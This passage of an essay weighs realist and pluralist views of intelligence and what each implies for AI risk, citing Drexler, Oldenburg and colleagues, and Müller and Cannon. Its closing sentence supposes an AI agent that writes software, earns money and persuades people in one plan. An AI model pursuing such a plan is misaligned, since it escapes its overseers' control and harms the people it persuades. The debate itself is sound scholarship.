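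But a view of intelligence doesn't determine which risk is greater. A realist could expect companies to use one general method to build many limited services, as Drexler recommends, while a pluralist could expect a company to combine hundreds of unrelated abilities in one agent. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed positions and note that some researchers take both kinds of risk seriously.

Realists have to concede that great skill in one domain is poor evidence of skill in others, as the chess engine Stockfish shows. This weakens any argument that infers an uncontrollable agent from a single impressive ability. Müller and Cannon challenge realists to explain why a purely instrumental intelligence would threaten anyone outside its domain, and their challenge has force against such arguments. Realists also have to accept that a system can do serious harm long before it is general, and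 that any overall ranking depends partly on the tasks chosen by whoever does the ranking.

Pluralists have to concede that rough rankings predict performance within some groups, including language models. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and that if nobody can compare systems, it is hard to judge which ones are dangerous. Above all, denying that intelligence is a single thing doesn't rule out danger from a single agent. An agent that can write software, earn money and persuade people could use all three abilities in one plan, even if the abilities have nothing in common.
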